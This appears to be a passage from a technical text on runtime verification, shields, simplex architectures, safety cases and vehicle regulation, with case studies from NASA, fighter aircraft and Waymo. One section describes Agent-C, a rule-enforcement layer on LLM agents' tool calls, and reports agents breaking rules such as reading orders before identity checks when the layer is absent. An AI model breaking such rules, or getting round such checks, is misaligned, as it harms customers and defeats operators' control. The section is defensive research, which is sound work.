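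Each verdict applies to one moment. The whole rule begins with "always", so a monitor can find it violated but can never confirm it while the robot is still running. Monitoring tools therefore produce a stream of timestamped verdicts instead of a single answer. Rozier describes two kinds of observer, a small program that monitors one formula. An asynchronous observer reports true or false for a moment once the answer is settled. A synchronous observer reports at every step and may output "?".

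If the robot had halted for an instant at 1.25 s, the verdict for 0.75 s would have been true. The monitor therefore has the same gap as the formula and would pass the creeping robot. It would also report a violation that never happened if the robot stopped briefly at 1.1 s and moved off again, because the readings would miss the stop.

Perez, Goodloe and Dedden list five steps for engineers in *Runtime Verification of Hard Realtime Systems with Copilot*: specify the property, identify the signals to record, generate the monitor, write the code that responds to a violation, and install the monitor. Copilot, a language that NASA helped to develop, can do the third step by turning short rules into C programs that use a fixed amount of memory and time. An example on its website switches a heater on below 18°C and off above 21°C. Another NASA tool, Ogma, can generate monitors from requirements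 written in FRET, but users have to decide for themselves how to respond to a violation, according to Space ROS's *Ogma*.

### Finding the fault behind a violation

A verdict of false means the system has broken a rule, but several faults can break the same rule. Rozier's group built R2U2, the Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit, to help tell these faults apart. It feeds the verdicts of temporal-logic observers into a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of each fault given the evidence.

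Rozier's example is a drone's magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field. Its manual lists five possible faults. The sensor can fail, its transmitter can have an error or an overrun, and the receiver in the flight computer can have an overrun or an underrun, which means data arrives too fast or too slowly. Six observers check the sensor's signals over time, and the network has one node for each fault. Diagnosing many of the faults requires evidence from more than one observer.

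Suppose a drone has either a receiver overrun or a failed sensor, and that before the flight the overrun was four times as likely as the sensor failure, a ratio invented for this example. One observer checks that the readings change when the drone turns, and another checks that data is not piling up at the receiver.

| Fault | Relative likelihood beforehand | Breaks the turning rule | Breaks the data rule |
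|---|---|---|---|
| Failed sensor | 1 | 90% of the time | 5% of the time |
| Receiver overrun | 4 | 30% of the time | 95% of the time |

If only the turning rule fails, the weight for a failed sensor is 1 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the weight for an overrun is 4 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.06. A failed sensor is then about 14 times as likely. If both rules fail, the weights are 0.045 and 1.14, and an overrun is about 25 times as likely. The drone should ignore a broken sensor but might only need to restart an overloaded receiver, so the difference matters. The method depends on somebody knowing such percentages, which is hard for faults that rarely happen. (The calculation also assumes that, for a given fault, the two observers err independently.)

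### Five kinds of runtime requirement

Rozier found that the requirements that work well on a flying drone fall into five kinds, which differ from the patterns engineers use at design time. The right-hand column shows them adapted to the delivery robot.

| Kind | Example from a drone | Version for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A laser altimeter's readings count only below its ceiling | The laser scanner reports only distances within its range |
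| Rate | No reading shows the aircraft falling faster than gravity allows | Measured speed never jumps by 3 m/s in a tenth of a second |
| Relationship | Three altimeters agree, apart from noise | When the wheels turn, the laser scanner shows the lobby moving past |
| Control sequence | After a take-off command, the engines start before the aircraft taxis and climbs | After a delivery order, the lid locks before the robot leaves |
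| Consistency | The flight computer and autopilot agree on the next waypoint | The planner and the lid controller agree on the address |

Most of these rules are easier to write than the ones about people, because an engineer can take them from a datasheet, the laws of physics or the design. They mainly check whether the machine is in working order, but they can also expose a false assumption about the environment. For example, if the wheels turn but the robot does not move through the lobby, it is probably slipping on a wet floor.

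Monitors can also check rules about people. Farrell and colleagues describe one that checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse against limits from standards for robots that work beside people. In the debris-catching case study, monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced.

### Where R2U2 and Copilot have run

By 2016, R2U2 had flown on two kinds of NASA drone, and Copilot's monitors had flown on a small aircraft. *R2U2 Playground* (2025) adds a sounding rocket, a small satellite and NASA's humanoid robot, Robonaut2, to R2U2's platforms. According to *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, the first attempt to install R2U2 on the robot failed because the hardware had too little room for it, and the researchers had to redesign R2U2's core algorithms.

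NASA's Langley Research Center was using Copilot to monitor drone test flights in early 2025. Perez and colleagues report that NASA classifies the monitors as "Mission Support Software". These deployments show that monitors can fit on small flight computers and keep up with the data. They are weaker evidence of how many accidents monitors prevent, since a list of installations doesn't include the faults the monitors caught.

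The most ambitious planned use was on Gateway, a space station NASA intended to put in orbit around the Moon. Its Vehicle System Manager would run the station when no crew was aboard and ground controllers were not in charge. *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* describes how this software passes measurements to R2U2, which checks them against assume-guarantee contracts and returns verdicts for the software to respond to.

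Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026) also used R2U2 on the ground, to test the station's schedules before anyone sent them up. Their program simulates a schedule many times with random delays and failures, R2U2 checks every run against the contracts, and another tool traces each violation to the task that caused it. A realistic schedule produces thousands of verdicts per run, so finding the failures that matter is a separate task. The monitor may never run in lunar orbit, because NASA paused Gateway indefinitely in the month they presented this work, to concentrate on a base on the Moon's surface (The Planetary Society, *'Ignition'*, 2026).

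### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the trace above, the monitor reports the violation at 1.25 s, too late to prevent it. To enforce a rule, software has to act earlier. In a simplex architecture, a complex controller drives the robot most of the time, and a simple, verified backup takes over while it can still keep the robot safe. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

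The difficulty is finding that moment. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, separate the states that obey the rules now from the smaller set in which the backup can keep obeying them. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not yet hit anything, but no brakes can save it. The switching condition uses the smaller set, here called S:

- Predict the state that the complex controller's command would lead to.
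- If that state is in S, carry out the command.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup's command.

For the delivery robot, the backup is to brake at 4 m/s², and S contains the states where the barrier function h = distance − 0.5 − speed²/8 is not negative. Suppose the robot is driving at 1 m/s towards a person standing still and makes ten decisions a second.

| Distance now | Distance if it drives on for 0.1 s | h at that point | Decision |
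|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 m | 0.75 m | 0.125 | Drive on |
| 0.75 m | 0.65 m | 0.025 | Drive on |
| 0.65 m | 0.55 m | −0.075 | Brake |

Braking takes 0.125 m, so the robot stops 0.525 m from the person. In general, a robot that starts in S stays there, because every command that passes the test keeps it in S, and so does braking. This proof doesn't depend on the complex controller, so the team can replace that controller without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that developers still need some confidence in the complex controller. A bad one would keep triggering the backup, and the parcels would arrive late or not at all.

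The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. Returning control as soon as the danger passed might make the robot jerk between driving and braking, which is unpleasant for passengers in a car and wears out machinery. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) requires a larger margin for the return. If h can fall by at most λ in one step, the backup takes over when h < λ and gives control back when h > mλ, where m is a whole number greater than 1. With λ = 0.15 and m = 4, a stationary robot would wait until the person was more than 1.1 m away.

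Some systems are too complicated for anyone to calculate S in advance. The software can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe. This also allows an unverified backup, as long as the software checks each escape plan the backup produces. If the backup fails to find a new plan, the robot follows the last plan that passed the check.

### Automatic rescue in fighter aircraft

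In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

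Hobbs and colleagues present this system as the simplex idea with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. When that path would come within a margin of the terrain on a stored map, the system performs the manoeuvre.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated and several years old, so the current total may well be higher. These figures are good evidence that a simple backup can save lives when the danger is easy to predict, as it is with mountains, but people moving through a lobby are harder to predict.

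The system's first requirement is to do no harm, its second is not to interfere, and its third is to prevent collisions. A pilot can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false alarm would probably make pilots do so. The developers therefore needed to know how late a rescue had to begin to avoid being a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that a rescue would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

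The system also has to detect when it should not act. It stays off during landing and refuelling, and when a part it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person. A slow delivery robot is more like the lift than the fighter in this respect.

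### Replacing only the actions that break a rule

Unlike a simplex switch, which temporarily replaces the complex controller, a shield leaves it in place and changes only the actions that would break a rule. The term "shield" comes from machine learning, where researchers use shields to keep a system safe while it learns by trial and error.

The battery rule from the discussion of synthesis gives a simple shield. The robot is safe as long as it has at least as many units of charge as steps to the charger. Suppose it has six units and is five steps away. Whether it moves or waits, it will have five units left. Moving closer would put it four steps away and waiting would keep it five steps away, so the shield allows both and lets the planner choose. Moving further away would put it six steps away, so the shield blocks that move.

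Speeds and steering angles vary continuously, so there a shield can look for the permitted command closest to the one the planner wanted. A common method limits how fast the barrier function may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The smaller h is, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. For the delivery robot at 1 m/s with α = 2 per second, this works out as an acceleration of at most 8h − 4:

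| Distance to the person | h | What the shield requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.125 m | 0.5 | Do not speed up |
| 0.875 m | 0.25 | Brake at 2 m/s² or harder |
| 0.625 m | 0 | Brake at 4 m/s² |

The shield intervenes earlier than the simplex switch did, but more gently. If the planner was already braking hard enough, the shield changes nothing.

A robot can avoid every collision and still fail at its job. For example, a delivery robot with only a collision shield could take a harmless detour that uses up the charge it needs for the last parcel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing safety filters for cars mostly check collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is possible. Its framework instead tests whether a command leaves the car able to reach its remaining checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and stay within its remaining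 budget.

### Rules for agents run by language models

Some AI agents act by calling software tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that checks each call against temporal rules before it runs. One rule for a shop's customer-service agent is that it must confirm who the customer is before it reads an order. With O for "at some moment in the past", a first attempt might be

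G(read_order → O identity_confirmed)

The rule in Agent-C lets the agent read an order only after the customer has confirmed their identity and the software has checked in the shop's records that the order exists and belongs to that customer. If the rule required only a confirmed identity, the agent could read anybody's order once any customer had confirmed theirs.

Agent-C keeps a list of past calls and their results. When the language model proposes a call, a solver checks whether the list would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If not, the call does not run and the model has to try again. With open-weight models, Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing the call, but with commercial models it has to ask for a whole new call.

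Kamath and colleagues tested the system on simulated retail and airline tasks. These are the results for two commercial models, both now old:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules without Agent-C | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| Followed the rules with Agent-C | 100% | 100% |
| Completed the task within the rules without Agent-C | 71.8% | 66.1% |
| Completed the task within the rules with Agent-C | 75.2% | 70.6% |

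The design should produce a 100% score, since a call that would break a rule never runs. The score shows only that the agents followed the rules as written, and a missing rule would not have lowered it. The rise in task success is more interesting because people often expect safety checks to reduce it. Part of the rise may come from the definition of success, which counts a task only if the agent also followed the rules. But blocking forbidden calls could easily have left the agents stuck, and it usually didn't. The smaller open-weight model Qwen3-32B went from completing 26% of the retail tasks to 53%.

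Other safeguards did less well. Across the open-weight models, agents followed the rules 74% of the time on average with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as the judge, and 82% with AgentSpec, which checks formal rules but cannot express conditions on the shop's records. Without any safeguard, the average was 38%.

This approach suits rules about what must happen before a call, because the software can enforce them by refusing the call. It can't enforce a rule like "every complaint eventually gets an answer" this way, because refusing calls doesn't produce an answer.

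Robots are harder to control this way. Each check takes time, and the model has to try again after each refusal. A customer in a chat can wait a second or two, but the delivery robot has only half a second to stop, and a learned filter such as Pre-VLA uses up a good part of that on a single check. Refusing a refund leaves the shop's records unchanged, whereas a robot keeps rolling while its language model generates another command. The robot therefore needs a backup command ready before the check begins.

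### When enforcement fails

Monitors and shields rely only on sensor data. If the camera misses a person, the monitor reports no violation and the shield lets the robot drive on. A rule relating the camera's output to a laser scanner's can catch some of these errors, but not those that affect both sensors.

In other cases the sensors work but the warning still comes too late. Suppose somebody steps out from behind a pillar 0.55 m in front of the robot, which is driving at 1 m/s. h is already −0.075, so no command can keep the robot 0.5 m away. Even with full braking, it would stop about 0.43 m from the person. The team can prevent this only by making the robot slow down before it reaches the pillar. If a person might appear 0.55 m ahead, speed²/8 must be no more than 0.05, which limits the robot to about 0.63 m/s. That calculation ignores the time the robot needs to detect the person, so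 the real limit would be lower.

The delivery robot can stop if something goes wrong. An ordinary aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup may be to fly in a circle that is clear of obstacles, and a spacecraft's may be to enter a safe orbit. Circling is safe only until the fuel runs out, so somebody has to solve the problem before then. Similarly, Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft out of a dive, but a pilot still has to land it. Stopping may also be dangerous for machines that can do it, such as a dressing robot when somebody's arm is halfway through a sleeve.

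A machine's backups can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave the area where it has permission to fly. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the boundary while it climbs. A single system that handles both dangers together might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more and takes longer to build. Separate backups are easier to verify one at a time, but the switch that chooses between them then needs the most checking.

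## Safety cases, certification and keeping specifications current

A team that has taken the delivery robot from hazard analysis to runtime monitor will have a proof about the planner, records of brake tests and months of camera data. None of these alone shows that the robot is safe enough to work in a lobby. A safety case is the argument that connects them. It starts with a claim that the robot is safe enough for a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence.

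### A safety case for the stopping rule

Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known notation, which dates from 1998. Its elements are goals (the claims), strategies (the reasoning that divides a claim), solutions (the evidence), context, assumptions and justifications.

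For the delivery robot, the top claim might be "The robot does not injure anyone in this lobby by failing to stop." The strategy is to show that the stopping rule is right, and then that each part does its share within the half second.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that obeys the stopping rule injures nobody by failing to stop | Hazard analysis, and people's judgements of borderline recordings | Nobody runs at the robot |
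| Perception reports anyone within 2 m in 0.2 s, and fails in at most one encounter in a million | 3 million encounters without a failure | The lobby is lit, and the people in it resemble those in the data |
| The planner orders a stop within 0.05 s of a report | A model-checking proof | The software matches the model |
| The brakes stop the robot within 0.25 s of the order | Brake tests | The floor is dry and the speed is at most 1 m/s |
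| The robot leaves service when the floor is wet or the lights fail | Tests with deliberate faults | The light and wheel-slip sensors work |

This case fails at the first row because the creeping robot can obey the rule and still push somebody over. Even if the other four rows were perfect, they would not fix this.

Even a strong proof of one sub-claim can add only a little confidence in the whole case. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of five sub-claims, and the doubts are independent. The reviewer's confidence in all five together is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the planner's proof removes all doubt about the third row, that confidence rises only to 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Reviewers rarely have such exact numbers, but effort is better spent on the weakest row.

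A safety case needs separate claims about the system's fallback behavior. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects mines, where there is no GPS and a failure could start a fire or an explosion. Its developers focused on showing that it can retrace its path and land safely after losing its signal.

Some assumptions in a safety case matter more than any of its evidence. Yan and colleagues reproduce a textbook diagram that rests partly on the assumption "All hazards have been identified", which no test or proof can establish. The people who write a safety case also usually want it to succeed. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe.

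### Generating the evidence from a model

Teams usually produce proofs separately and cite them in the safety case. When the software changes, nothing forces anyone to rerun the proofs, so the case may cite a proof about an older version. In February 2026, Yan and colleagues at the University of York published a method that makes the proofs part of the case.

The engineer models the robot's software in RoboChart, a state-machine language with an exact mathematical meaning, and writes each requirement using templates in restricted English. A program turns the requirement into a formal assertion and passes it to a suitable tool. The model checker FDR checks requirements about the order and timing of events, PRISM checks those about probabilities, and the proof assistant Isabelle can handle models with too many states to search. Another program then adds the result to the safety case as evidence.

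One of the team's case studies is a mail delivery robot with a rechargeable battery. For this robot, FDR would check the requirement "never drive with the lid open", and PRISM would check "run flat on fewer than one trip in 10,000". Another case study is a robot that removes screws and adapts when it encounters a new type of screw. The researchers suggest that such a robot could renew its safety case before each adaptation and refuse any change for which the evidence fails.

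The whole update can run automatically if only the model changes, but a person has to step in when the requirements change. The method fills in the lower levels of a case that people have already partly written, so it would update the third row of the table, and people would still have to update the first. It proves properties of the RoboChart model, so the case still assumes that the running software matches the model.

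### What aviation asks for

None of the main rules for aircraft or cars requires a formal specification. Aviation comes closest because it has written guidance on how a company can earn credit for one.

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard that American and European authorities still accept for aircraft software. It requires links in both directions between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Its supplement DO-333 lets a company replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis on three conditions: the notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must never declare a false property true, and the company must state and justify its assumptions. The company must still run some tests on the real hardware.

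DO-178C incorporates formal specification, as Rozier writes, but only in the sense that authorities accept it. A company can still write every requirement in English and win approval. Proofs can earn certification credit in place of some tests, which is valuable because tests for critical aircraft software are expensive. Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proofs in the A380's software even before DO-178C.

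DO-178C is poorly suited to learned components because nobody can trace any one of a network's millions of parameters to a requirement. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for components that finish learning before they fly. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI. These efforts focus on the training data, the operational design domain and the learning process. The agency has studied formal methods as a source of evidence for neural networks but has not made them compulsory.

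### What road rules ask for

Rules for automated cars have converged on the safety case. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) says that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures in electronic systems, already requires one. It extends the idea to driverless vehicles, from development to scrapping. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case for the whole autonomous product and lists topics it must address. UL 4600 prescribes no method, so a formal specification can serve as evidence, but the standard doesn't set how much weight it carries.

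In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum put the same requirements into two treaties, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Under the 1958 agreement, when one member country approves a vehicle, the others recognize that approval. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

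The rules are not yet in force under the 1958 agreement. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, UN Regulation 185 takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an estimate of about a month.

Manufacturers will have to submit a valid safety case, run an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no numerical performance requirements and mandated no technology. The draft did require that "the driving behaviour of the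 ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". To express this as a simple safety property, G ¬causes_collision, somebody still has to define "causes". A formal specification is therefore optional under the UN rules, and each authority has to judge its value.

Some details are still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a guidance document dated 13 November 2026 on how to apply the rules and structure the safety case. In October, Japan proposed examining whether driving systems that consist of a single AI model need separate requirements, because accidents involving them are hard to reproduce and explain.

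Individual countries and the EU add their own rules:

- **United States.** Sidley expects that the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards must be specific and objective. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is updating its voluntary guidance, with safety cases as one proposed topic, and is taking comments until July 2027.
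- **Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The government has planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. Before Parliament chose this standard, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart had consulted on three options, and some people replied that all three were too low or that a standard must be measurable. The Act itself does not require a formal specification.
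- **European Union.** The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out an approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, and its current version dates from March 2026. Separately, the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. As The National Law Review reported in July 2026, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the later one for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. These duties include risk management and documentation, but not formal specification. For cars and aircraft they apply mainly through those industries' own rules.

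### Finding what a change affects

A safety case describes a system at one moment, but the system and its surroundings change afterwards. Keeping the case current depends on traceability, which means recording the hazard behind each requirement and every proof, test and monitor that checks the requirement. Engineers can follow these links forward from a hazard to find out whether anything guards against it, or backward from a failed test to find out who might get hurt.

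Rozier's proposal to store specifications as a graph suits this task. In a graph database, each item is a node and each relationship is a link, so a program can follow a chain of links of any length. For the delivery robot, one chain runs from the camera to the person detector, then to the signal "near", the stopping rule and the hazard of hitting somebody. When an engineer changes one item, the program finds everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

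| Change | Evidence to renew | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| New planner code | The proof | Minutes of computing |
| New brake pads | The brake tests | An afternoon |
| Retrained person detector | Data from 3 million encounters | 100 days for a hundred robots |

If the company retrains the detector every month, it will replace each version before the evidence about it is complete. Replaying recorded encounters through the new version is much faster, but the recordings show how people reacted to a robot running the old version. If the robot brakes later with the new version, people may step aside differently.

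The search can stop early at any part whose new contract can replace the old one. This is easy to establish for a planner with a proof, but showing that a new version of a detector guarantees at least as much as the old one takes a lot of work.

Each piece of evidence also has to record the version of everything it relied on. If the team changes the meaning of "near" from 2 m to 3 m, the formula G(near → F[0,0.5 s] stopped) stays the same, but every earlier proof and test was for a different rule. Definitions, assumptions and system models therefore need version numbers, just as formulas do.

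Reusing a specification carries a similar risk. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight because guidance software from Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. The engineers had left the relevant calculation unprotected because the speed stayed within limits on Ariane 4. With a graph linking the software to that assumption, they could have seen that the assumption needed rechecking when the rocket changed.

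Field data can show that a safety claim does not hold, even when nobody has deliberately changed anything. Regulators and companies use safety performance indicators, which are measurements that warn of safety problems before or after a crash. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study of two such indicators, following distance and time to collision, on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, following distance would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. The robustness of the delivery robot's distance rule could serve as a similar indicator.

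A graph helps only if the links are right and there are enough separate parts to link. A program can extract some links from the formulas, since each formula includes the names of its signals. For a model that goes straight from images to movements, almost every claim depends on a single node, so retraining the model puts all of those claims in doubt.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then driving past them. The company's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

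Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the bus's way and moved on. In simplified form, the software had two rules:

- G(bus_signals → ¬proceed)
- G(impeding → proceed)

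They conflict whenever both conditions are true, as the delivery robot's rules did when a person stood beside a blocked fire exit. According to the report, the feature existed earlier, but this behaviour appeared only with the August release. In effect, the old software relied on the assumption G ¬(bus_signals ∧ impeding), and the new predictions made it false.

A realizability check on these two rules would have found the conflict before any release, unless the team had written down that assumption. If it had, a graph would have linked the assumption to the prediction software and marked the assumption for rechecking in August. Both possibilities require Waymo to have had explicit rules resembling these formulas, and the recall report does not establish that it did.

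The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. An incident in Atlanta on the same date led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, near children who were getting off. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had it. On 2 December the company decided to issue a formal recall. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

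The fix stopped the software from giving priority to moving out of the way. In the simplified rules, the second formula becomes

G((impeding ∧ ¬bus_signals) → proceed)

At least four violations came after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 incidents in all by late January 2026. The district had asked Waymo in November to suspend its service while school buses were running, and a district spokesperson said the company refused. When the NTSB opened an investigation in January, Waymo said that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week and that it was confident they did so better than human drivers.

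At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin one January morning. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

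The revised formula does not prevent this, because the car acted as though bus_signals were false. The specification would need another requirement, for example that one person's answer cannot release the car while its cameras still show flashing red lights. That rule would sometimes make a car wait behind a bus unnecessarily, but the delay seems acceptable near a school bus.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. That count is not adjusted for how much the fleet was driving. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, so later changes may have fixed what the recall did not.

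In two other recalls, Waymo restricted its cars' operating conditions before it had a software fix. In one, cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA (2026). In the other, cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, and NHTSA reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving. In contract terms, the company strengthened its assumptions while it worked on the guarantee. Such changes also need to be traced, because cars that stay off freeways drive more on other streets, where different claims have to hold.

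### Should regulators demand formal specifications?

The school-bus case supports those who think regulators should hold formal specifications. NHTSA opened its first investigation partly to find out how the cars' software was designed to follow school-bus law. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the agency again set out to examine the car's "intended behavior", Blad reports. If regulators had held a formal specification, they could have looked up the intended behaviour at once, checked the rules for conflicts themselves, and compared one company's rules with another's.

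Opponents can point to the same case. "Stay stopped while the bus's lights are flashing" is about as easy to formalise as traffic law gets, yet a remote worker's mistake was central to the January incident. A company that has to submit formulas will work hardest on what formulas capture well, such as following distances. It may neglect whether its cars recognise wheelchair users, or what its remote staff can see on their screens. HORIBA MIRA (2023) advised Britain's transport department against prescriptive approval for low-speed automated vehicles because the technology was changing quickly and no standard method of assurance existed. It recommended safety case reports instead, which leave companies free to choose their methods.

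That advice is a good reason not to prescribe one logic or tool, but a weaker reason to accept a safety case whose central rules are vague. Such a case rewards persuasive writing, and the Nimrod review shows how serious the consequences can be. A regulator could require formulas only where the law already sets a clear rule, as it does for stopped school buses, red lights and speed limits. It could also require a list of every hazard that no formula covers, with the evidence the company relies on instead. Inspectors could then spend most of their time on that list, which would discourage companies from neglecting it.

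Giving credit for formal analysis without requiring it, as aviation regulators do, would probably not be enough for American robotaxis. Aircraft makers write formal specifications partly to avoid expensive tests that regulators would otherwise require. Robotaxi companies that certify their own cars have few compulsory tests to avoid, so the regulator has little to offer them in exchange for writing formal specifications.
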